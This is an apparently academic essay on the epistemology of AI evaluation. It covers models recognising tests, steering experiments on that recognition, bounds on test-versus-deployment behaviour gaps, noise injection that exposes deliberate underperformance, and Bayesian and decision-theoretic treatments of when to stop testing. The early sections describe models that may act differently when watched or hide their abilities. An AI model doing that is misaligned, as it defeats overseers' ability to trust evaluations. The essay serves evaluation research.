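Recognition reduces the value of a test only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues deliberately did not study whether it does. They note that a model might behave better because someone is assessing it, or worse because it treats the consequences as imaginary. A tester who knows only that the model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether the measured failure rate is too low or too high.

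Earlier studies found that models refuse harmful requests more often when they mention being tested, but blatant requests may make both refusals and mentions of testing more likely. Suppose half the requests in a benchmark are blatant and half are subtle. The model mentions a test in 50% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, and it refuses 90% of blatant requests and 50% of subtle ones, whether or not it has mentioned a test. Overall, it will then refuse 83% of requests when it mentions a test and 64% when it doesn't. This 19-point gap comes entirely from the difference in requests, and a larger benchmark of the same kind would reproduce it.

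Researchers try to get past this by changing whether the model recognises a test. They adjust the network activity that goes with recognition and watch whether the model's behaviour changes. Feng and colleagues point out that this assumes the adjustment affects behaviour through recognition. It may also affect behaviour directly, if the same parts of the network contribute to both.

In their own experiment, Feng and colleagues found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level for the other sentences reduced mentions of tests to at most 1.4% of answers, and refusals fell too. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect on mentions of tests. In Alibaba's QwQ-32B, refusals fell even among answers that would not have mentioned a test, and fewer mentions of tests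 explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. About half of the drop came from changing the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned, and the model still rarely mentioned tests.

A fall in refusals after such an adjustment is therefore weak evidence about how much of the original behaviour depended on recognition. Recognition may still affect refusals. The same adjustment also reduced an internal sign of recognition that the model hadn't put into words, and some of the remaining drop could come from that.

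A tester doesn't need to look inside the model to find out whether a particular cue, such as a sentence about scoring, changes its behaviour in a set of tasks. She can run the tasks with and without the cue and compare the failure rates. If the true rates are 0.5% with the cue and 1% without it, about 4,700 runs of each version give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison wouldn't show whether some other cue changes the model's behaviour, because the version without the sentence is still a test.

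### More realistic tests

If a test looked exactly like real use, no model could behave differently because of it. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound for tests that come close. Let V be the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any behaviour, and let I be the amount of information that the model's input carries about which of the two it is in, measured in nats. Then, if the two are equally likely beforehand,

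V ≤ √(2I).

An input that identified tests perfectly would carry about 0.69 nats of information about whether it was a test, and the bound would then allow any difference in behaviour. At 0.005 nats, no behaviour could differ in frequency between tests and real use by more than ten percentage points. The bound holds for every model, whatever its aims, because a model can't respond to a difference that isn't in its input.

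Similarly, if the best possible guesser is wrong in a share e of cases when tests and real sessions are equally common, V is at most 1 − 2e. OpenAI's first simulation of its staff's coding sessions misled a guessing model only 11.6% of the time, which would allow a difference of up to 77 percentage points. With better tools, the error rate rose to 49.5%, which would reduce the limit to one point.

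A limit of one percentage point is reassuring for common behaviours but much less so for rare ones. An agent that wrongly deletes files in 0.1% of simulated sessions could do so in 1.1% of real ones. The limit also assumes that OpenAI's guesser was the best possible. Another model might detect a difference it missed, and for the reason Mahran gives, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists.

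Replaying real conversations removes many cues that a model is being tested, but may leave others. Li and colleagues had a new model rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations. Conversations that started with Claude still looked more like real use than those that started with GPT or Gemini models. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the new model, as OpenAI does when it replays its own users' conversations.

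### Records of real use

Records from deployment avoid the problem of imitating real use. If an agent fails in 0.1% of tests but 2% of real sessions, a reviewer who reads 150 random sessions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A large gap between the two rates is therefore easy to discover once the model is in use. Detecting small gaps or very rare failures takes as many sessions as it would in any other test.

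The reviewer has to assume that her sample is representative, that she can recognise a failure, and that the model doesn't respond to signs of monitoring. The last assumption is easier to defend if the review happens after the model has acted and nothing in the model's input refers to the review. OpenAI has found GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about monitoring in some evaluations, so this assumption is worth checking.

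The evidence also arrives too late to inform the first release, although a company can release the model to a few customers and review their sessions before releasing it more widely. The records may contain no evidence about abilities that ordinary users never ask for. For example, a million sessions about spreadsheets provide little evidence about whether a model could help to attack a power grid.

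### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro argues that the most natural way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to record the model's internal activity as well as its responses. Two models that respond identically in every test may still compute their responses differently. If researchers can see that difference, the models no longer fit the evidence equally well. Konigsberg (2026) makes a broader case for such evidence in *Beyond Behavior*. He compares AI evaluation to psychology before the late 1950s, when many researchers accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. He points out that when we infer people's inner states from what they do, we also rely on what we know about their bodies and development.

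It is hard to establish what an internal measurement means. Heidari and colleagues' direction hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. Yet when they pushed the activity of four models along it, the models mentioned tests more often, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction is evidently connected in some way with recognising tests, but a reading from it doesn't show that the model has recognised a particular test, or that its behaviour depends on that recognition.

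Evidence from inside the model is also one-sided. If a measurement differs between two inputs, the model must represent them differently. A matching measurement may mean that the model represents them alike, or that the measurement lost the relevant detail. Mahran concludes that such a measurement can establish that a distinction is present, but can establish its absence only if it preserves everything in the representation it reads. A researcher who finds no sign that a model recognises a test therefore needs independent evidence that her method would have detected that recognition.

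Altering a model can provide evidence that testing it unchanged can't. Mahran describes experiments in which Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights, the numbers set during training. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but when the researchers had told models to underperform, some amount of noise raised the score in each of the 17 combinations of model and benchmark. An unexpected improvement is good evidence of hidden ability. A lack of improvement is evidence against hidden ability only if noise disrupts the underperformance before it damages the ability.

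### Equal fit without equal credibility

Two hypotheses that fit the same tests needn't be equally credible, as Laudan and Leplin argued. Santos-Grueiro considers the objection that training favours simple behaviour, so a policy that depends on cues should be unlikely. He replies that ordinary training methods produced one in his demonstration. This shows that such policies are possible, but not how often they arise when nobody is trying to create them, which a tester needs to know to form a prior credence.

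Kitcher's demand for a serious rival is easy to meet here, but the rival may still be improbable. The history of similar models would be better evidence of how probable it is. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were off by a median factor of 1.5, which suggests that most of the common kinds of misbehaviour don't change drastically between simulation and use. The comparison is less informative about severe or very rare behaviour, and about models that recognise tests better than their predecessors.

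Whatever a tester's prior, more tests can't help her decide between two hypotheses that predict the same test results, because the likelihood ratio stays at 1. Suppose she has a credence of 0.95 that an agent wrongly deletes files in one session in 10,000, both in tests and in real use. She gives the other 0.05 to the hypothesis that it fails at the same rate in tests but wrongly deletes files in 2% of real sessions. Her expected failure rate in deployment is then about 0.11%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the hypothesis she thinks is probably false. If that rate is too high for the intended use, she would do better to review a few hundred sessions from a limited release than to repeat the tests.

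## Convergence: whether accumulating tests forces agreement

Two testers may start with different credences, say 0.05 and 0.5, in the hypothesis that an agent misbehaves only with real users. According to an old idea in probability theory, they will eventually agree if they see the same results and reason correctly. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937. It became popular with Bayesian statisticians because it adds some objectivity to probabilities that begin as personal opinions. If the idea is right, enough tests will make the choice of prior irrelevant.

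### How the odds move

For independent runs, the odds on a hypothesis after n results are

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

where each L is the likelihood ratio of one result. Suppose two evaluators consider only two possibilities for the file-handling agent, that it never wrongly deletes files and that it does so once in 1,000 runs. A clean run has a probability of 1 if the agent never fails and 0.999 if it fails once in 1,000 runs. Each clean run therefore multiplies the odds on "never" by 1/0.999, or about 1.001. One run makes almost no difference, but 1,000 of them multiply the odds by 2.7, and 10,000 multiply them by about 22,000. The table follows an evaluator who starts with a credence of 0.5 in "never" and a sceptic who starts at 0.01.

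| Clean runs | Odds multiplied by | Evaluator's credence in "never" | Sceptic's credence in "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 2,300 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 0.99995 | 0.996 |

The two people's credences move apart before they converge. After 2,300 clean runs, the gap has grown from 0.49 to 0.82, although neither person has made a mistake. Each result multiplies both people's odds by the same amount, so their odds still differ by a factor of 99. Their credences end up close only because both approach 1, where even a 99-fold difference in odds is a small difference in credence. If the agent does fail once in 1,000 runs, a failure will probably turn up within a few thousand, and both credences in "never" will immediately drop to zero.

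This process can't raise a credence in "never" that starts at exactly zero, since zero times 22,000 is still zero. It also can't change anyone's credence if the rival hypothesis is that the agent fails only outside tests, since every clean test then has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Theorems about the long run

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved what Vovk believes was the first general theorem on the subject. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything that might happen in an endless series of results. The theorem's main condition is that Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero probability. The person with probabilities Q should then be certain that the two will come to agree, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero as results accumulate. If the condition also holds with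 P and Q swapped, both people should be certain of this.

Two evaluators can fail to meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition even if neither rules out any finite series of results. Suppose one is certain that an agent fails in exactly 1% of runs and the other is certain that it fails in exactly 2%. Both give some probability to every finite series of results, but each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects, and they will go on predicting 1% and 2% however many failures they see. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary for this kind of agreement.

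People can agree about future results and still disagree about what explains them. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a theorem about hypotheses that the evidence separates, meaning that no two of them fit the same complete, endless body of evidence. Each person should then be certain that her credence in the true hypothesis will approach 1, and any two people will come to agree if they are "not dogmatic with respect to each other". Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, explains that this requires them to give zero probability to the same hypotheses.

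Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives an example of evidence that fails to separate hypotheses. Someone hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and has to work out both whether the coin favours heads or tails by two to one and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will settle the bias but provide no evidence about the type of coin. If an agent might fail only in real use, whether Gaifman and Snir's theorem applies therefore depends partly on whether the evaluators collect records of real use as well as tests.

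Both theorems also assume that the data never end, but a developer may withdraw a model within a year, which ends the evidence about that version. Some researchers study a weaker kind of agreement that covers only the next few results instead of the whole future. That would be enough for many evaluators, but the guarantee in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) also applies only to people whose probabilities are close enough to begin with.

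### Earman's and Belot's criticisms

John Earman thought that the theorems had strong assumptions and weak conclusions. Eagle agrees, and adds that we can't tell from them how long agreement will take, so they can't explain why scientists agree now. In the example above, the sceptic needs about 9,200 clean runs to raise her credence in "never" from 0.01 to 0.99. If the rival were a failure rate of one in a million, she would need about 9.2 million, though the theorem holds in both cases.

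However long the test, there is also some prior that it would hardly affect. Someone who started with a credence of one in 2.2 million in "never" would still be at only 1% after 10,000 clean runs. She isn't dogmatic in Gaifman and Snir's sense, and enough clean runs would eventually convince her, but a company deciding whether to release the agent can't wait that long. It can instead ask what range of priors the people involved hold. If nobody's credence in "never" started below 0.01, everyone's will be at least 0.996 after 10,000 clean runs. This calculation covers only the people and hypotheses included in it, but it gives an answer for a finite test, which the theorems don't.

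Belot objects to the certainty that the theorems imply. They show that a person will converge to the truth "with probability 1", but that probability is her own, so she must be certain of success even on problems where failure is typical. One such problem is deciding whether an endless series of binary digits, revealed one at a time, encodes a rational number, that is, whether the digits eventually repeat the same pattern forever.

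A hostile source could make any Bayesian fail at this task. It shows her a repeating pattern until she is 90% confident that the number is rational, then irregular digits until she is 90% confident that it isn't, and so on. If she keeps changing her mind, her credence never settles. If at some stage she never reaches 90%, the source continues with the same kind of digits, and she never becomes that confident of the truth. Belot shows that Bayesians who are open-minded in a certain sense fail on typical sequences, yet must give their own failure a probability of zero. By "typical" he means that the exceptions form a topologically negligible set, one built from countably many sets that each leave gaps in every interval.

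Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that this standard of typicality defeats itself. In a topologically typical sequence of heads and tails, the share of heads keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Someone who matched her credences to Belot's standard would have to be almost certain of this before the first toss, which would be immodest. Kadane and colleagues think modesty means letting new facts resolve disagreements, and they use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to explain how that can happen.

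Adam Elga replies in *Bayesian humility* by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. A Bayesian who drops this rule can doubt that she will converge. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest credences Elga proposes can converge to certainty in something false, which seems a serious drawback.

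The dispute matters less for claims about failure rates than for some other claims about AI models. Belot accepts that when runs are independent and each has a finite number of possible outcomes, as with coin tosses, a prior that gives some credence to every interval of possible rates will almost certainly lead to the truth. His criticism is stronger against a developer's claim that a fault has stopped for good. However long the agent has gone without failing, it could fail again right after the evaluators become confident, just as the source of digits could change its pattern.

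### Agreeing about the flags but not about the failures

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even slight doubt about these probabilities can prevent agreement for ever. They consider two people who see the same endless series of signals, each a or b, and want to know whether the world is in state A or state B. If both know that each signal is right 80% of the time, they will learn the state whatever their priors, because in the long run 80% of the signals will be a in state A and 20% in state B.

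Now suppose that neither person is quite sure how accurate the signals are. One is nearly certain that the accuracy is within a quarter of a percentage point of 80%, and the other is nearly certain that it is within a quarter of a point of 81%. Each also gives a tiny probability to the possibility that the accuracy could be anything at all. As the signals accumulate, both people learn the long-run frequency of a, called ρ. Each person's final odds on state A are then

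prior odds × f_A(ρ)/f_B(ρ),

where f_A(ρ) and f_B(ρ) are the probability densities that the person gave to that frequency in each state.

If ρ is 80%, the person who expected 80% becomes almost certain of state A. The person who expected 81% (or 19%, in state B) can't attribute the difference to chance, because the series is endless. She has to conclude that the signals have some unknown accuracy. On that assumption, she considered a frequency of 80% equally likely in either state, so she returns to her prior. If the two people started with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 in state A, their final credences will differ by at least about 1/3, whatever the frequency. Each was nearly certain from the start that they would learn the truth and the other person wouldn't.

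Their disagreement doesn't conflict with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because they agree completely about how likely the next signal is to be a. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people usually care about the state, not the signals. They compare this to a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest the detectors were wrong.

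Whether a small doubt prevents agreement depends on how people spread their probability over accuracies far from the one they expect. For some common distributions, including the normal distribution, a small enough doubt leaves only a small disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that, if the doubt is small enough, the two people's credences stay close for a long time before they separate. With 1,000 signals, a true frequency of 80% can easily produce an observed frequency of 81%, so both people treat the result as what they expected. With a million signals, the sampling error is only about 0.04 points, so a one-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. Real evaluations may often stop while people still agree.

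Doubts about a grader are often large enough to cause disagreement much sooner. Suppose the file-handling agent either never fails or fails in 1% of runs, and two evaluators start with a credence of 0.5 in each possibility. They know that the grader catches 90% of failures and that its false-alarm rate is either 0.5% or 1.395%. One evaluator trusts the grader and gives the lower false-alarm rate a credence of 0.9, while her colleague distrusts it and gives that rate a credence of 0.1.

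Suppose the grader flags 1.395% of runs. By the misclassification formula, we should expect this rate if the agent fails in 1% of runs and the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but also if the agent never fails and the false-alarm rate is 1.395%. Ten thousand runs are enough to make the other two combinations very improbable, but no number of runs can distinguish between these two. The evaluator who trusts the grader now has a credence of 0.9 that the agent fails, and her colleague has a credence of 0.1. They began with the same credence about the agent, and the same results led them to disagree. Both now expect the grader to flag 1.395% of future runs.

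Testing the grader will help the two evaluators agree, but running the agent again won't. Suppose experts find 2,000 runs that were definitely acceptable, and the grader flags ten of them. This result is about 2,250 times more probable if the grader's false-alarm rate is 0.5% than if it is 1.395%. The distrustful colleague's credence that the agent fails rises from 0.1 to 0.996, and the other evaluator's rises above 0.9999. This works only if both trust the calibration.

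### Claims that tests can refute, verify or only approach

Convergence theorems start from people's credences. Formal learning theory, which Kevin Kelly and others developed from work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, starts from the claims. In Kelly (2022), in *Formal Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science*, one of the main questions is which theories people can reliably tell apart with a given kind of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the basic definitions:

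- A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite number of observations will eventually prove it.
- It is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number of observations will eventually disprove it.
- It is decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable.
- It is decidable in the limit if some method will eventually settle on the right answer and keep it, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

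The encyclopedia's first example is an ornithologist who wants to know whether all the ravens she will ever observe are black. The claim that they are is refutable, because one white raven would disprove it, but it isn't verifiable, because the next raven could always be white. If the grader is always right, "The agent never does X in any run we observe" is also refutable but not verifiable. The opposite claim, that it does X in at least one run, is verifiable but not refutable.

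Both claims are decidable in the limit. The ornithologist can say "all black" after the first black raven and change her answer only if she sees a raven of another colour. This way she ends up with the right answer and changes her mind at most once. But she may never know that she has reached it, because "no bell tolls" when she does, as William James put it. A cautious tester who waits for 10,000 clean runs before saying "never" also ends up with the right answer, and so does a reckless one who says it after the first. Decidability in the limit is therefore no guide to when to release a model.

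On Harding and Sharadin's definition, "the agent can do X" means that it would succeed reliably in some set-up. Learning theory explains why such claims are easier to establish than to rule out. If each claim in a list is verifiable, the claim that at least one of them is true is also verifiable, even if the list is endless. But the claim that all of them are true is guaranteed to be verifiable only if the list is finite. Ruling out a capability means showing that the agent would not succeed reliably in any set-up, and testers could try endless prompts and harnesses.

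Claims about rates don't fit the original definitions. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time could still land tails a million times in a row, so no finite series of tosses strictly proves or disproves anything about its bias. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) uses a definition that allows a small chance of error. A claim is statistically verifiable if, for any limit on that chance, some method meets two requirements. If the claim is false, the chance of accepting it never exceeds the limit at any sample size. If the claim is true, the chance of accepting it approaches 1 as the sample grows. *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference* (Genin and Kelly, 2018) proposes treating such inferences as the statistical counterpart of deduction, since they are nearly infallible.

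By this definition, "the agent fails in fewer than one in 1,000 runs" is verifiable. If it is true, the real rate is some distance below the threshold, and a large enough sample will show this. "The agent's failure rate is exactly zero" is refutable but not verifiable, like the claim that the photon has no mass. *Confirming the Null* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and argues that scientists overemphasize hypotheses that give an exact value, since data can refute them but never confirm them. It recommends hypotheses that give a range instead.

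A fallible grader changes what it takes to refute or verify these claims. A single flag no longer disproves "never", but a tester who knows the grader's error rates can still refute the claim, with a small chance of error, by showing that the flag rate is higher than false alarms alone would produce. If she knows only a range for the false-alarm rate, such as the earlier 0.5% to 1.5%, there are some false claims she can't refute with any number of runs. For example, an agent that fails in 0.5% of runs and an agent that never fails could both have a flag rate of about 0.95%.

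The table shows where each claim belongs, assuming independent runs and, in the last two columns, a grader that catches 90% of real cases of X. Here "can do X" means the agent does X at some rate above zero in a particular set-up.

| Claim | Grader always right | Error rates known | False-alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never does X | One case refutes it | A flag rate above the false-alarm rate refutes it, with a small chance of error | Only a flag rate above 1.5% refutes it |
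| Can do X | One case verifies it | A flag rate above the false-alarm rate verifies it, with a small chance of error | Only a flag rate above 1.5% verifies it |
| Does X in fewer than one in 1,000 runs | A large enough sample verifies it, with a small chance of error | A larger sample verifies it, with a small chance of error | Only a flag rate below about 0.59% verifies it |

In the first two columns, all three claims are also decidable in the limit. None of them is in the last column, because a flag rate of 0.95% is consistent with both answers no matter how many tests are run. Other flag rates could still settle the question. If the grader flags only 0.55% of runs, for example, the agent must be below the threshold for any false-alarm rate in the range.

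Whether testing can settle a claim also depends on background assumptions. The encyclopedia describes a dispute in the 1990s about whether psychologists could work out how the mind's modules are connected by studying how healthy and brain-damaged people respond to stimuli. Clark Glymour argued that some arrangements of modules would produce the same responses, so no amount of this evidence could tell them apart. Jeffrey Bub then showed that a complete set of behavioural observations would be enough if the modules could be connected only in certain ways. Inferring an AI model's inner organisation from its behaviour requires a similar restriction, and the evidence for that restriction must come from something other than more tests of the same behaviour.

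## Total evidence: the ideal of using everything, and the value of one more test

When tests of behaviour can't settle a question, a tester may still have training records, users' complaints or measurements from inside the network. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a credence should rest on all the relevant evidence available, whatever its source. This ideal differs from the "all possible evidence" in the definition of exact underdetermination, which includes results that nobody will ever obtain. A tester can follow Carnap's rule after ten runs or ten million, because it applies only to the evidence she has. The rule doesn't cover whether she should get more, which depends on the resources another test would take and whether its result could change a decision.

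### Jones's life expectancy

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, discusses a version of the puzzle behind Carnap's rule that involves a man called Jones. Suppose that 85% of people aged 50 to 60 will live at least another 15 years, but only 75% of people aged 55 to 65 will. Jones belongs to both groups, so he seems to have both an 85% chance and a 75% chance of living that long. The usual solution is that each calculation leaves out some of the evidence. Being in both groups means that Jones is between 55 and 60, so we should use the figure for that age group.

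Schurz (2024) states in *The Principle of Total Evidence* that if E is all the relevant evidence a person has, her credence in a hypothesis H should be P(H | E). The file-handling agent from the earlier sections wrongly deleted files in 0.9% of customers' sessions overall but in 2% of those with full access. An operator who knows that a session has full access should therefore put the chance of a wrongful deletion at 2%.

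She can ignore evidence that makes no difference to the probability. Schurz's example is a factory hiring someone for heavy work. If the factory has no direct information about applicants' strength, their sex is relevant, because men are stronger on average. Once it has tested each applicant's strength, their sex adds no further information. Similarly, a developer's good reputation may matter to a buyer who knows nothing else about a model, and matter much less once she has read the model's records.

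### Suppes's objections

Suppes doubted that people need a separate rule about total evidence. Weather forecasters estimate probabilities and people catch balls without listing everything they know. Statisticians often leave out some of their data because using all of it would be unwieldy. Deductive logic has no such rule. If all humans are mortal and Jones is human, then Jones is mortal, whatever else we know about him. Suppes was suspicious of a new principle that applied only to inductive reasoning.

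Carnap has a good reply to the comparison with deduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he placed the requirement in the methodology of induction. On this view, each of Jones's percentages is correct relative to the evidence it is based on, and the requirement determines which one to act on. Deduction needs no similar rule because adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, whereas adding evidence can lower a probability. The forecaster can satisfy the requirement without a list if her estimate reflects everything relevant that she knows.

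Suppes's own solution uses the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B)P(B) + P(A | not B)P(not B).

If someone is certain of B, the second term is zero and P(A) equals P(A | B). Anyone whose credences are coherent has therefore already accounted for every fact she is certain of. Someone who is certain that Jones is in both age groups can't coherently keep both the 85% and the 75%. The puzzle arises from mixing probabilities from before she learned his age with probabilities from afterwards.

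Schurz thinks this isn't enough, because real people don't have complete and coherent credences. They remember a few relevant facts and estimate from those, so they benefit from a rule to look for the rest. Coherence also doesn't stop anyone from dismissing unwelcome evidence. A developer who finds a worrying log could lower her credence that the log is genuine and still be coherent.

Suppes thought a harder problem remained, that of deciding what should count as evidence. Far more happens around us than we can attend to, and the laws of probability don't determine what we should notice. In AI evaluation, a thousand agent sessions produce commands, error messages and pages of written reasoning, but a grader may reduce each session to a pass or a fail. A tester who then uses every verdict is still leaving out most of the evidence.

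### What a test is worth

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if a probability based on less is equally correct relative to that evidence. I. J. Good answered in 1967 that using more evidence leads to better decisions on average.

Suppose a developer has a credence of 5% that her new model is unacceptable. Releasing an acceptable model would gain her $10 million, releasing an unacceptable one would lose her $100 million, and withholding the model either way would gain her nothing. Without a test, the expected value of releasing it is 0.95 × $10 million − 0.05 × $100 million = $4.5 million, so she should release it.

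Now suppose she can run a free test that flags 80% of bad models and 10% of good ones. The table shows how each result contributes to the expected value of releasing the model.

| Result | Chance of this result with a good model | Chance of this result with a bad model | Credence that the model is bad | Contribution if released ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 85.5% | 1% | 1.2% | 8.55 − 1 = 7.55 |
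| Flag | 9.5% | 4% | 29.6% | 0.95 − 4 = −3.05 |

If she released the model regardless of the result, the two contributions would add up to 4.5, as before. But she can withhold it after a flag, which replaces the −3.05 with zero and raises her expected value to 7.55. The test is therefore worth $3.05 million to her.

Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the available choices, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results. Someone who decides now has to pick one choice for every result. Someone who waits can pick the best choice for each result separately. So

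max over j of Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≤ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × max over j of EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ),

where EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of choice Aⱼ after result Eₖ. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. If each American state can have whichever tax system produces the highest income there, total income will be at least as high as under any single national system. The two sides are equal when one choice is best whatever the result, in which case the evidence is worth nothing.

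The theorem is about averages, so a particular test can still make things worse. In the example, there is a 9.5% chance that the test will flag a good model and the developer will miss out on $10 million.

Carnap's rule concerns evidence a person already has. Good's theorem about collecting new evidence also applies to this evidence if checking it takes no time, effort or money. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good argued that consulting one's own records is also an observation.

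The idea was older than Good's paper. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published another in 1931, soon after a year's visit to Cambridge. Her example was a playing card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, but if it has a mark on its back and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the chance is 1/5. Torsell describes two arguments Hosiasson gave about a series of bets. If the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, the bettor will win at least as much with more information as with less. Even if they don't match, the winnings the bettor expects, calculated from those probabilities, will be at least as high with more information.

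The theorem also applies to predictions. Schurz points out that its choices can be forecasts and its utility a score for accuracy, so a researcher who doesn't decide whether a model is released has the same reason to use all the free evidence.

Good's proof assumes that the person becomes certain of what she has observed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain observations, using Richard Jeffrey's method of updating. Suppose the developer hears the test result over a bad telephone line and is 70% sure that it was a flag. Her credence that the model is bad should then be 0.7 × 29.6% + 0.3 × 1.2%, or about 21%. An unreliable grader doesn't in itself require this extension, because the tester can be certain that the grader flagged a run without being certain that the run failed. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) proves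 a similar result for uncertain evidence in the form of likelihood ratios.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* shows that the result needs surprisingly little information about how someone will learn. Roughly, she must trust the change in her credences in advance. If she supposes that she will end up with a credence of 0.3 in some claim, her credence on that supposition should already be 0.3. A developer doesn't satisfy this condition if she expects colleagues who want to meet a deadline to talk her out of her worries.

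### When free evidence can do harm

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The evidence costs no money, time or opportunities.
- Getting it doesn't change how any of the choices would turn out.
- The person has precise credences, will update them correctly and will then choose the best option, and she knows all this in advance.
- The possible results are mutually exclusive, and she can tell which one she got.
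- Her choice isn't itself evidence about the facts that determine how it turns out.

Observing something can change it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader who will enjoy a crime novel less after learning the ending. Secret test items may similarly lose their value, since each use gives them another chance to leak.

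The value of a test depends as much on the developer's future decisions as on her future beliefs. If her board will release the model whatever the test shows, the test is worth nothing. If the mere fact of testing would alarm the board so much that it withheld the model even after a clean result, running the test would lower her expected value from 4.5 to zero.

Ahmed and Salow's main example concerns the fourth condition. Someone glances at an unmarked clock with one hand, which has 60 possible positions. She can judge the hand's position only to within one step. If it is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so her credence that the position is even rises to two thirds. If the hand's position is even, her credence that it is odd rises to two thirds.

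Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is even. Before looking, neither bet is worth buying. After looking, she will always buy the losing one, so she would do better not to look. This argument assumes that she can't tell exactly what she has learned. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that this assumption is controversial. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, reaches a similar conclusion from two general assumptions, that a person's evidence can include facts about the outside world and that she should update by conditionalising on it.

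This problem seems unlikely to affect a tester reading a printed score. She is more likely to have trouble with imprecise credences, because she often doesn't know a test's error rates. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem does not hold for people with imprecise credences under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide.

In a version of the release example, the developer's credence that the model is bad is still exactly 5%, but she knows only that a new test's detection rate and false-alarm rate are each between 10% and 90%. A flag could be nine times as probable from a bad model as from a good one, or only a ninth as probable, and so could a clean result. Whatever the test shows, her credence will therefore widen to a range of 0.6% to 32%. If she follows a cautious rule and releases the model only when releasing is better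 than withholding at every point in the range, she will withhold it after either result. She would have released it without the test, so by her current estimate the free test costs her $4.5 million.

Bradley and Steele prefer theories that permit people to avoid free evidence in such cases to theories that require them to avoid it. A more practical solution for the developer is to measure the new test's error rates before relying on it.

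The last condition excludes some puzzles about prediction. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Some decision theorists recommend taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the money is there. Skyrms points out that someone who reasons this way would refuse a free look inside, because after looking they would take both the box and the $1,000 whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty. Schurz replies that advice about what to choose makes sense only if people are free to follow it, and that these puzzles violate that assumption. Decisions about releasing a model rarely have this structure.

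### When to stop testing

Releasing the model has a higher expected value than withholding it if the developer's credence that it is bad is below 10/110, or about 9.1%. Another test has value only if its result could move her credence across that threshold.

After a clean first test, her credence is 1.2%. If the test always misses the same bad models and wrongly flags the same good ones, repeating it will give the same verdict, so the repeat would be worth nothing even if it were free. This is the same kind of irrelevance as in Schurz's hiring example, because the first verdict already contains all the information in the second.

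A second test with the same error rates and independent mistakes is also worth nothing after a clean first result, if it is the last test she can run. Even if it flagged the model, her credence would rise only to 8.6%, so she would still release it. But a third test could then change her decision, because two flags out of three would raise her credence to about 43%. If she runs the second test, and runs the third only if the second flags the model, her expected value rises by about $0.64 million. She would need about 1.1 further tests on average, so the plan is worth following if each test costs less than about $580,000.

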